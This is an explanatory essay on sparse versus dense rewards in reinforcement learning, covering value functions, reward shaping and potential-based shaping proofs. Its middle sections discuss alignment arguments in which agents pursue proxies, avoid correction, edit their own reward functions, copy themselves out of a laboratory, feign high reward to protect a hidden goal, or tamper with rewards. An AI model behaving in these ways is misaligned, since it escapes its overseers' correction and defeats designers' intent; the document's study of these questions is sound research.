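# Sparse environmental rewards, dense learned rewards, and how agents drift between them

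## Sparse rewards, dense rewards and what counts as drift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program is called the agent, and it acts on an environment, such as a board game, a simulated robot arm or a set of exam questions. At each step the agent observes its situation, or state, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and training adjusts it so that actions that led to reward become more likely.

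The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one game, say, or one attempt at the task), with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps reduces the discounted value of a reward of 1 to about 0.35.

The environmental reward, also known as extrinsic reward, is the reward that comes from the task itself and that the designer cares about. It is often sparse, meaning zero at almost every step. A chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Designers have a good reason to keep it sparse, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. But an agent can learn little from a reward that is nearly always zero, so it usually also learns from a dense signal, which is a score for every step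 or nearly every step. The designer may supply this signal, or the agent may form it during training. Drift begins when the agent follows the dense signal instead of the reward it stood in for.

All of this assumes that a goal can be expressed as a sum of numbers. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that this "reward hypothesis" is conditional, since a standard reward function can express someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires a ranking of every possible pair of outcomes, so a designer who thinks that happiness and justice are incomparable cannot write both into one reward. An agent may therefore follow its environmental reward exactly and still fail to do what the designer wanted, which is a fault in the reward and a separate problem from drift.

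### Why a rare reward teaches so little

An agent faces a lock with ten levers, each of which goes left or right. It sets them one after another and receives a reward of 1 if all ten are correct and 0 otherwise. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so random tries succeed once in 1,024 on average, and an agent that has made 1,024 of them still has about a 37 per cent chance of having received only zeros. Those zeros don't show the agent whether it is getting closer, since it receives the same reward for nine correct levers as for none.

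The reward for opening the lock is one number for ten choices, all of which mattered. A won game of chess contains strong moves, idle ones and perhaps a blunder that the opponent missed, but they all get the same credit from the single point at the end. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this kind of lock, a standard example in the theory, to show how badly a simple exploration rule called ε-greedy can fail. The rule usually takes the action that looks best so far and occasionally takes a random one. In one-step problems, its regret (the reward lost by not acting optimally) grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, compared with √T for better methods. In the lock, its regret grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) analyses a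 similar chain that shows why. Each step has two actions, and the wrong one ends the episode. Until the agent has reached the end once, it has no information about reward, so undirected exploration amounts to a uniformly random policy.

Ten more levers lower the odds to about one in a million. The test problem in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is a lock with ten actions per step, where random play succeeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

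An agent can also overcome sparse rewards without a dense reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration*, Morere, Francis and colleagues (2020) treat finding the first reward as a search problem. They run a path-planning algorithm until it finds a route to success, then use that route as a demonstration from which the policy starts. Most practitioners use a denser signal instead, and many algorithms build one whether or not the practitioner intends it.

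### From one payment to a signal at every step

The signal that such algorithms build is a value function, or critic: a learned estimate of the return still to come from a given state. Picture a corridor of six cells. The agent starts in cell 1, moves one cell left or right at a time, and receives 1 on entering cell 6, where the episode ends. Every other step pays 0. The usual way to learn the values is the temporal-difference update, which changes the estimate V(s) for the state that the agent has just left:

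V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the return now expected, minus the return expected one step earlier.

Suppose α = 1 and γ = 0.9, every value starts at zero, and the agent always walks straight to the right. The first walk changes only V(5), which goes from 0 to 1 on the last step. On the second walk, the step from cell 4 to cell 5 still gives no reward, but cell 5 now has value 1, so V(4) becomes 0.9. The third walk raises V(3) to 0.81, the fourth raises V(2) to 0.729, and the fifth raises V(1) to 0.656. The reward is still zero everywhere except at the end, but the agent now has a learned value for every cell, and these values increase towards the goal.

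These values depend on the policy as well as on the corridor. An agent that tosses a coin for each step, and stays put when it bumps into the left wall, takes longer to arrive, so discounting eats more of the payment:

| Value of cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks straight to the goal | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Agent steps left or right at random | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.298 | 0.450 | 0.703 |

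An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) side by side. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a widely used one. Suppose that the actor still tosses coins and the critic has learned the lower row of the table. From cell 3, a step right produces a temporal-difference error of 0.9 × 0.450 − 0.298, or about +0.107, and a step left produces −0.107. The environment paid nothing in either case. PPO collects a batch of such steps and, for each action, adds up the errors from that point on, with less weight on later ones. The total estimates the action's advantage, meaning how much better things went than the critic expected. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, limits how far one update can move the policy, and refits the critic. As the actor improves, the critic's numbers climb towards the upper row.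 (Some language-model training dispenses with the critic and scores each answer against a group of answers to the same prompt.)

A critic can pass reward back to earlier states only after the agent has received some. In a simulated task from *First return, then explore* (2020), a robot has to grasp an object and put it on one particular shelf, and it gets a reward only when the object is there. PPO trained on this task for a billion frames without receiving any reward, so its critic had no basis for valuing one state over another.

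### Four things that go by the name of dense reward

A shaping reward is one that the designer writes and adds to the environmental reward, such as 0.1 for every step to the right in the corridor. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, describes this as common practice but cites navigation as a case where a good local reward may be hard to write. A bonus for reducing the straight-line distance to the target, for example, can lead an agent into a dead end.

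An intrinsic reward comes from a computation inside the agent. It is often a bonus for novelty that is large on the first visit to a place and smaller on each later one. *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that an intrinsic reward may augment or replace the environmental reward. Intrinsic reward does not guarantee success. In the robot experiment with the shelves, an agent that earned intrinsic reward for touching the object never learned to grasp reliably and found no environmental reward.

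A learned reward function is a model trained on examples or people's judgements to score behaviour. The agent then trains on these scores as if they were rewards from the environment.

All three enter the return, so they can change which policy is best, though one form of shaping reward provably does not. A value function, by contrast, only estimates future reward, so the agent earns nothing just by standing in a high-value cell. Suppose a programmer mistakenly gives the agent V(s) as a reward at every step, and the corridor lets it stand still. Its best plan is then to stop in cell 5, beside the goal, and collect 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 10, while finishing the task is worth 1.

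The confusion comes partly from the standard formalism, in which reward both teaches the agent and defines what it should maximise. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that these roles are separate in natural agents. On this view, a biological reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. The mind estimates basic value and tries to maximise it. Temporal-difference learning still converges on the right values if the signal is unbiased evidence, but it fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as sweetness would be for an agent whose hidden target is healthy eating.

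This is a philosophical proposal about minds, and an engineered agent need not contain such a hidden quantity. But the distinction between what teaches an agent and what the agent seeks still applies. A signal can teach an agent throughout training without becoming what the agent seeks, and an agent can end up seeking a signal that nobody meant as a goal.

### Three kinds of drift and how to test for them

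Abel and colleagues criticise reinforcement learning for having a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. "What the agent is pursuing" therefore has no agreed formal meaning, and we can't read an agent's goal off its code. A workable definition of drift has to be based on behaviour, so we define it as a change in which signal best predicts what the agent does. This definition covers at least three different failures, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

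#### The policy optimises the dense part of its reward

In the corridor example, suppose each step right earns a shaping reward of 0.1 and steps left carry no penalty. An agent in cell 5 can enter cell 6 for a total of 1.1 or shuttle between cells 4 and 5 forever for a discounted return of 0.47, so finishing is better. If the shaping reward is 0.4, finishing yields 1.4 and shuttling yields 1.89, so the best policy under the training reward never completes the task. Shuttling becomes the better choice once the shaping reward exceeds about 0.27, and nothing about the corridor makes this threshold apparent to the designer.

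Researchers build this trap into benchmarks on purpose. In the lock from *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 0.1 when it falls off the good path, while completing the full combination earns 1. The small reward is easy to collect and rules out the large one for that episode. *PC-PG* (2020) uses a harsher version with two locks of length H, where each step along the good path carries a penalty of 1/H and a step into a dead state carries none. A complete walk adds up to a penalty of about 1 and ends in a reward of 5 or 2, depending on the lock. An agent that has never seen the far end learns to head for a dead state quickly.

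Strictly speaking, such an agent has failed to find the task's main reward rather than abandoned it. The test helps to tell these cases apart by removing the dense reward and continuing to train on the environmental reward alone. Removing the dense reward without further training shows nothing, because a trained policy does not normally take its reward as an input when it acts. If the shuttling stops and the task score rises, the dense reward was keeping the agent shuttling. If the agent only wanders, as it probably would in a lock of a hundred steps, the dense reward may have been misleading, but the underlying problem is exploration.

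#### The learned value parts from the true return

Here the reward can be exactly what the designer intended while the agent's estimate of it is wrong. Temporal-difference learning updates each state's estimate using the estimate for the next state, so errors spread to earlier states. If V(4) is wrongly set at 1.5, the agent learns a value of 1.35 for cell 3 and then 1.215 for cell 2.

To check the critic's estimates, we can run the policy, record V at each state it visits, and after the episode compare each value with the discounted return that followed. An estimate of 0.81 in cell 3 is correct if the reward arrives on the third step from there. Where outcomes are random, the comparison needs an average over many episodes. A mismatch may also be temporary, because the critic takes time to adjust when the policy changes. A critic trained on the coin-tossing agent puts cell 3 at 0.298, and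 if the actor has since learned to walk straight, that estimate is far too low until the critic has adjusted to the new policy.

The harm from a wrong value estimate depends on the algorithm. In Q-learning, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, so errors in those estimates directly affect its behaviour. A PPO policy does not use its critic after training, so a bad critic affects behaviour only through the updates it distorted during training.

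#### The policy pursues a proxy

A proxy is something that accompanied the environmental reward in training but is distinct from it. For example, if a lamp hangs over the rewarded cell and that cell is always at the right-hand end during training, "go to the lamp" and "go right" earn identical returns. The critic's estimates are accurate for both, so comparing them with outcomes would reveal no error, and there is no dense reward to remove.

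The experimenter can tell them apart by moving the lamp and the reward to the left end and starting the agent in the middle. If the agent goes right, it was following the direction. If it goes left, it was following the lamp, the reward, or something else that moved with them, and the experimenter needs a further trial, with the lamp over an unrewarded cell, to narrow that down. If it dithers, it has probably just lost its competence off-distribution (in a situation unlike those it met in training), which is poor evidence for any particular proxy. A single trial after training also can't show whether the agent ever followed anything else, so the experimenter has to save copies of the policy during training and run the same trial on each.

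#### Drift in the other direction

All three kinds of drift can also reverse, moving the agent back towards the environmental reward. A novelty bonus shrinks as places become familiar, so the task's own reward has more influence. The update that made a critic's estimates wrong also corrects them: if cell 6 stops giving reward, then with α = 0.5 the value of cell 5 halves each time the agent steps from there into cell 6, and is below 0.001 after ten such steps. An agent that has learned to go right will unlearn it if training continues with the lamp and its reward in varied places. But these reversals require further learning and visits to the situations where the signals disagree. An agent whose wrong estimate keeps it out of a cell will not collect the experience that would correct the estimate.

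## The argument that agents come to follow their own dense signals

A bonus that fades and a critic that lags behind its policy make drift look like a passing fault. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, think a lasting version of it is what we should expect from capable agents. The argument has four premises:

1. A sparse reward comes too rarely to choose single actions by, so a capable agent needs a dense evaluation of its options.
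2. At the moment of choice, the agent goes by that evaluation and not by the reward.
3. Training ties the evaluation to the reward only in situations that the agent visits.
4. Where the two part, correction may come too late, or the agent may avoid it.

So an agent in an unfamiliar situation takes the action its evaluation scores highest, even if another action would earn more reward, and it may keep doing so.

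Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, gives most of this argument for agents that make plans. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain why training might produce the wrong evaluation. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. But Byrnes means a value function that a programmer included on purpose, Hubinger and colleagues mean a goal that training happened to produce inside a neural network, and Turner means a collection of learned habits of thought, which might not include a score at all. Some objections therefore defeat one version but not the others.

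### A sparse reward is too rare to choose by

Suppose the agent in the six-cell corridor has a perfect map but can look only two steps ahead. From cell 3, it can reach cell 1, 3 or 5 in two steps, and none of these paths gives any reward. To choose between them, it needs an estimate of the value of the cell where each path ends. With the values learned for walking straight to the goal, two steps right are worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, while a step right and a step back are worth 0.9² × 0.81, or about 0.66, so the agent goes right. A chess program that can't search all the way to checkmate has the same problem on almost every move.

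One objection is that some training methods have no critic. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest, the agent plays out a whole episode, and training then adjusts the probabilities of the actions it took according to the return. No component scores the individual steps, so the agent may have no dense evaluation to follow. Turner contrasts this with DQN, a form of Q-learning, in which the agent consults such an evaluation whenever it acts.

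I think this objection succeeds against the premise as worded.

A capable agent needs some way to tell good actions from bad ones at each step, but a stock of habits ("at this junction, turn right") can do that without scoring anything. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through options for ones that rate highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it does no such search.

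A network trained without a critic could still turn out to be an optimiser in this sense, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. They expect this more often where training favours compact policies, because one search procedure can replace a long list of habits, and less often where training penalises slow computation. They offer theoretical reasons but no demonstrations, and they describe the conditions as very poorly understood. So we can't tell from the training method alone whether an agent without a critic follows a dense evaluation.

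### When the agent chooses, the reward has not arrived

The planning agent that Byrnes describes imagines a plan, judges it with its learned value function, and then either carries it out or doesn't. The reward function is used only after the agent has carried out the plan, to update the value function.

Byrnes's clearest example is that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. On his account, the brain's reward function would rate taking the drug as good, but the learned value function rates the plan as bad, and the person follows the value function. Some people also change the reward to match their values. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. This seems admirable from the person's own point of view, but an agent that edits its reward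 function to suit its current values is a problem for the programmer who wrote that function, because the programmer can no longer easily predict what the agent will end up trying to do.

The heroin example doesn't clearly show a value function diverging from reward. A value function estimates the return, not the next reward, and addiction can greatly reduce a person's later reward. Someone who expects heroin to ruin their life may therefore have an accurate value function. The example would show a real divergence only if the drug gave more reward over a whole lifetime than abstinence and the person refused it anyway. But it does get the order of events right, because the person decides before the drug has delivered any reward, using an estimate that came from other experience.

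Turner reaches a similar conclusion without a value function. When you eat pizza with friends, the taste releases reward in your brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so you mostly learn to seek pizza. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot learns to recognise rubbish and pick it up. It may later discover that the button drives its learning, but its training never strengthened any thoughts about getting the button pressed, so the discovery alone gives it no motive to press the button. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He first claimed that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, but withdrew the claim in November 2022 because it isn't true in general of the training methods he was discussing.

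#### Could a planner just use the reward function?

If the programmer gives the planner the reward function itself, the planner can simulate each plan and add up the rewards at every predicted step, without using a learned evaluation. This works in the corridor, where a planner in cell 1 needs to look only five steps ahead. The second premise is therefore false for such small, fully specified tasks.

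In a lock with a hundred steps, the planner can't simulate every combination, so it has to stop early and again use a learned value to estimate the rest. The reward may also depend on something no one can write as code, such as whether a person will like the result. The agent then needs a learned model of the reward. Hubinger and colleagues consider this design, with a model trained to predict the reward and a search procedure written by hand. Its advantage is that training favours accurate predictions even where an inaccurate one would have led to good behaviour. But the training data still don't determine the model's predictions in unfamiliar situations.

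Byrnes argues more bluntly that if you could write down exactly what you want the agent to pursue, you would have no reason to use reinforcement learning, because you could put that goal straight into the planner.

### Training covers only the places the agent goes

In a table of values like the corridor's, a cell that the agent never visits keeps its starting value. A neural network assigns values to unvisited situations too, but those values are by-products of updates made for other situations. Byrnes grants that most reinforcement-learning algorithms would end up maximising reward given infinite time in a finite environment that the agent explored completely. Outside those conditions, he thinks the result depends on the details of the algorithm.

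Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with a maze in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent earns the same reward whether it aims for doors or for red objects. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that goes straight to the red objects is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

Their general statement takes two lines:

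θ\* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's parameters and π_θ is the policy they produce. O_base is the objective used to score the policy in training, usually the expected return in reinforcement learning, and O_mesa is the goal inside the network. Training selects the parameters whose policy scores best on O_base. O_mesa affects that score only through the policy, so two inner goals that produce the same behaviour in training score equally well.

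More data of the same kind may not help. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else can turn it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants the lamp lit and an agent that wants the button pressed will both press the button as often as they can. The data do show that the reward depends on the lamp, because it arrives with the light and not with the press. But training that selects agents by their actions alone can't use this timing. A model trained to predict the reward at each moment can, so in this case a learned dense signal might track the reward better than the policy's own goal does.

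#### Why training might favour a quick proxy

So far, the argument gives no reason to expect training to favour either the right goal or the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it may favour the wrong one. An agent that cared only about reward would have to work out, while acting, which things around it lead to reward. Training can do some of this work in advance by giving the agent goals that are easy to recognise and usually lead to reward. The agent then spends its computation on making good plans. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that it should avoid stubbing its toe.

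This works only if the proxy has a fairly stable relationship with the reward. They think the pressure grows with the complexity of the environment, because there is more work to save and more proxies to choose from. A penalty on slow computation would make internal search less likely to develop. Where search did develop, the penalty would favour goals that are quick to compute, even if a goal that matched the reward would have performed better without the penalty.

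Their reasoning seems to fit sparse rewards especially well, though they don't single these out. If a reward comes a thousand steps later, an agent needs a lot of computation to work out how its present step affects that reward, but almost none to follow a goal like "get closer to the red thing". This is still a hypothesis about what training favours, with no estimate of how strong the pressure is.

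#### Could broader training close the gap?

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a post on an alignment forum, offers the most direct reply. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose whole machinery serves one fixed goal. The post argues that if an agent trains in many complex and very different environments, any proxy for the reward will diverge from it in at least one of them. The agent will score badly there and training will correct it, so the only goal that survives is the reward function itself. Scarce resources add to this pressure, because any effort the agent spends on other goals reduces its reward.

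This is hard to dispute in the maze. If training continues with some blue doors and some scattered red objects, an agent that heads for red things will lose reward until it changes.

In a long rebuttal, a commenter argues that an agent with some other goal, if it is smart enough to know how training works, can earn high reward in every training environment because doing so protects that goal. Training then has nothing to correct, however varied the environments are. The agent may learn exactly what the reward function is, as a fact about the world, without adopting it as a goal. The commenter also worries that the claim is circular, since it can't be proven wrong if every counterexample is taken only as proof that training wasn't diverse enough.

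The post concedes that current methods would probably miss the target, but predicts a long period in which the agent is too limited to evade correction and training keeps moving its goals towards the reward. Both sides expect broad training to correct a simple agent. They disagree about whether that correction will be complete before the agent is capable enough to interfere with it.

### Correction can come too late

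An agent that walks the wrong way down a corridor loses a few steps and learns from the mistake. Byrnes worries about plans that remove the chance to learn, such as the agent copying itself out of the laboratory or editing its own reward function. If the value function rates such a plan highly, the agent carries it out, and a later update doesn't help the programmer. This concern applies only to agents capable of such plans, so it has little relevance to a program that plays a simple game.

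Avoidance needs less capability, since an agent will stay away from something if it underestimates its value. Designers can force the agent to explore, but only up to a point. In a comment on Turner's essay, Byrnes observes that perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on your own head. Turner makes the same point about convergence theorems, the proofs that a learning algorithm eventually finds the best policy. He writes that if their conditions held for people, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would end up crossing the world to get it. Real agents can't try everything, so he thinks we can learn very little about them from the theorems.

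Turner then describes an agent that deliberately avoids correction. It has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. It understands its own training enough to foresee that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, and that it would then collect fewer raspberries. Since it judges that future by the number of raspberries, it stays out of the maze. The large reward never enters its training data, so the agent doesn't change.

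A commenter, jacob_cannell, calls this a bizarre mixture of abilities. He argues that an agent that can predict how a reward will change it can surely predict the reward too, and that a sensible planner would pursue it. He bets that EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model of its environment, would take the blueberry. Turner replies that he was describing conditions under which an agent could avoid the reward, without claiming to know when they would hold.

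They disagree about what the agent does with its prediction. An agent that ranks plans by predicted reward takes the blueberry, while one that ranks them by predicted raspberries can foresee the 100 points without this affecting its choice. EfficientZero is the first kind, since it trains its values on reward and plans with them, so a win for jacob_cannell on that bet wouldn't show what the second kind would do.

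### A well-informed policy may aim at the reward itself

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raises a different objection to the conclusion in his reply to Turner. He argues that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than a policy of trying to complete the task, because real rewards never measure the task perfectly. Training favours policies that get more reward, so he expects it to move towards policies that aim at reward.

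Turner answers that selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably comes with it. If the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. He adds that an agent which already cares about tidying up will see that learning to care about reward would leave more rubbish lying around, and will avoid that change. He still expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary motive, and he admits that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward because they are useful in all of them.

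Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argues that it matters how often reward and task differ. If they differ only when the agent seizes control of the reward process, training may never push it to distinguish them. If they constantly differ in small ways, as they do when people score the agent's work, the agent can almost always earn slightly more reward by thinking about what the scorer will like. Byrnes agrees, other things being equal, but notes that other features of training could favour a different policy that earns slightly less.

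Finnveden's point matters because most real rewards are of the second kind. It also makes Turner's conclusion less secure for agents trained on human judgements than for a robot with a simple rubbish sensor. But an agent that fits Christiano's account is no safer, because its accurate idea of what produces reward may lead it to reward tampering (acting on the reward process instead of doing the task).

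### Under-sculpted and over-sculpted desires

Byrnes describes both dangers as results of one process, in which training "sculpts" an agent's desires into an increasingly close approximation of future reward. If training stops too early, the desires are under-sculpted, and the agent pursues things that were only correlated with reward. If it goes too far, they are over-sculpted, and the agent exploits every mistake in the reward function. His example of over-sculpting is an agent that kidnaps people's families to get good feedback from them.

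To illustrate the difference, suppose the corridor gives a reward when something presses a plate in cell 6, and the designer wants the agent to walk there. If the plate is moved to the left end, an under-sculpted agent still walks right. An over-sculpted agent throws a heavy stone onto the plate if one is available. More training brings the under-sculpted agent's behaviour closer to what earns the reward. The over-sculpted agent has gone too far in that direction and no longer does what the designer wanted, because the reward only approximated the designer's goal.

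Drift back towards the reward is therefore a recovery only to the extent that the reward is right. Stopping all updates at some moment might prevent the worst exploitation, but Byrnes thinks this is too crude, because it would lock in whatever desires the agent had at the time and leave open how they extend to situations it has never met.

Byrnes suggests that human compassion works by a more selective pause in learning. In his account, the brain learns to recognise other people when they are physically present. When they are absent, it stops updating the part that recognises them but keeps using what it learned. That would explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat friends who will never find out. The theory is speculative, and he says he has no neat solution for machines.

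### A dense signal that rejects cheating

A designer might want an agent to follow its own evaluation when it conflicts with the reward, if the evaluation is better than the reward when the agent has a chance to cheat. The developer of weave-agent, an experimental language-model agent, designed it around this hope.

Weave-agent writes small programs to check whether it has completed each part of a task, and rewards itself when a check passes. Left alone, it could learn to write checks that always pass. To prevent this, the developer's approach ties the checks to occasional outcomes that a computer can verify, such as whether code runs without errors. Checks that come before verified success get credit, and training makes the agent more likely to write similar ones. Over time, the checks should become a dense stand-in for the sparse, verified reward. The developer expects a well-trained stand-in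 to lead the agent to reject opportunities to cheat early on, in favour of actions that complete the intended task.

A plausible mechanism is to credit dense checks according to later verified results. Suppose the agent has to clean a data file and then use it in a calculation. If it empties the file, a weak check ("no faulty rows remain") passes, but the calculation fails later and the check gets no credit. A better check would also count the remaining rows. This crediting works only against cheating that spoils a later verified result. If the agent can also fake the calculation, the same process credits checks that let the fake through. So the scheme relies on the final verification, where there are fewer results to guard, and any mistake there feeds back into all the dense checks.

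### How to test the premises

Each premise has consequences that an experimenter could look for:

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agents need a dense evaluation | As successes become rarer, agents that learn only from the final reward fall behind agents with a dense signal | Agents without one learn long tasks equally well from the same rare successes |
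| The evaluation guides the choice | With learning switched off, changing the evaluation changes what the agent does, and changing the reward doesn't | The agent changes course as soon as the reward function changes |
| Training ties evaluation to reward only in visited situations | The two agree in training and part in new situations, and broader training narrows the gap | They agree equally well in situations unlike any in training |
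| Correction can fail | With learning switched on, the agent recovers where it still visits and stays wrong where it keeps away | It recovers everywhere, including places it had been avoiding |

The first test needs agents that already sometimes succeed. The second provides little evidence about a policy that never receives its reward function as an input, but it is more informative about planners that could consult that function.

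An experimenter can distinguish Turner's view from Christiano's by offering the agent a choice between reward without the completed task and the completed task without reward. Turner uses this choice to define a reward optimiser. If Christiano is right, agents should choose the reward more often as they come to understand their training better. For weave-agent, the useful comparison is between a cheat that the final verification would catch and one that it would miss, because the proposed training gives the agent a reason to refuse the first but not the second.

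## What can be proved about adding a dense reward to a sparse one

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for leaving a building, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each entry into a doorway along the route. The agent can step in and out of that doorway and collect the bonus every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, and counting from the first entry, this loop is worth

0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.0

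Leaving the building is worth at most 1, so the best policy under the combined reward never leaves.

Learning agents find such loops. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, because part of every circle brought it closer. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) also cites a football robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

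A designer can rule out such loops in advance by giving the bonus a particular form.

### A bonus that the agent has to pay back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start by giving every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

F rewards the agent for moving to states with higher potential Φ and penalizes it for moving to states with lower potential. Adding F to the environmental reward provably leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever function of the state the designer picks for Φ.

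The proof adds up the shaping rewards along an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every later term except the last, and after N steps the sum is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer sets the final state's potential to 0. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't influence it because s₀ is set before the agent acts. This shifts every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

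The same reasoning applies to any later state. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which subtracts the same number from every action's return, so the best action doesn't change.

Suppose the doorway in the building has a potential of 0.1/0.99, or about 0.101, and every other place has a potential of 0. Entering the doorway still earns 0.1. Leaving it now incurs a penalty of 0.101, which is worth 0.1 at the time of entry because it comes one step later, so the loop earns nothing overall. Staying in the doorway forever earns nothing overall either, because each step there incurs a penalty of about 0.001, and the discounted sum of those penalties also cancels the 0.1.

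*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward that isn't of this form can make a worse policy optimal, except for rescaling all rewards by a positive factor. Some other bonuses are still harmless, such as the 0.1 for each step to the right in the six-cell corridor.

Without a suitable potential, a designer can still limit the loss of environmental return by capping the total bonus. If the discounted bonuses always total between 0 and B, the best policy under the combined reward falls at most B short of the highest possible environmental return, because the bonuses can't make up for a larger loss. A reward for relieving a need can work this way if it stops once the need is met. However, training that rescales rewards within a group of attempts can magnify even a small bonus.

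### Why the true value function is the ideal potential

One possible potential for the corridor, where γ = 0.9, is V\*, the value function of the best policy. A step right from cell 3 then earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and a step left earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.154. The final step into cell 6 earns the environmental reward of 1 minus the potential of cell 5, which is also 1, so it totals 0. Every correct step now earns 0 and every wrong step immediately earns a negative reward, so an agent that considers only the next reward can act perfectly.

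This reward is the temporal-difference error of a perfect critic. It also fixes the problem with using V(s) itself as the reward, which made stopping in cell 5 worth 10. Under potential-based shaping, each step the agent stays in cell 5 gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. Staying forever gives a discounted total of −1, while finishing gives 0.

A designer who knew V\* would have little left to train. In practice, the potential is a guess, perhaps based on distance to the goal or the number of subgoals reached. By the theorem, the best policy remains the best even if the guess is terrible, but learning may still be slow.

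*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that the shaping reward has the same effect on Q-learning as using the guess Φ(s) for the agent's initial value estimates. Suppose one agent starts with all its estimates at zero and receives the shaping reward, while another starts with its estimates for each state set to Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. Given the same experiences, both agents change their estimates by the same amounts at every update. Their estimates for a state therefore always differ by Φ(s) for every action, so the usual rules for choosing actions give both agents the same action probabilities.

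So a potential acts as an initial value estimate that experience then overwrites. Wiewiora points out that in tasks with a goal to reach, estimates that start too low can make the time to the first success grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying actions that turn out worse than estimated.

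Müller and Kudenko (2025) use this to improve shaping by adding a constant to the potential. With γ = 0.99, raising every potential by 10 lowers the reward by 0.1 on each step that doesn't end the episode. The ranking of policies stays the same, but an agent whose value estimates started at zero now gives untried actions higher values than tried ones.

The gain in speed can also be small. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal improvements over ordinary shaping. The potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their scale, though, which made them easier to tune. That fits the theorem, because a potential, unlike an ordinary bonus, can be doubled without risk of changing the best policy.

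### Where the guarantee stops

**The potential must not depend on the policy.** The leftover term −Φ(s₀) is harmless only if it is the same for every policy. Suppose the designer defines the potential as minus the bonuses that the current policy will go on to collect. Forbes and colleagues show that any reward then fits the formula, including the original doorway bonus. At the first entry, the looping policy has a potential of about −5.0, and subtracting that adds the 5.0 back to the loop's return. A frozen copy of a critic avoids this problem because it no longer changes with the policy.

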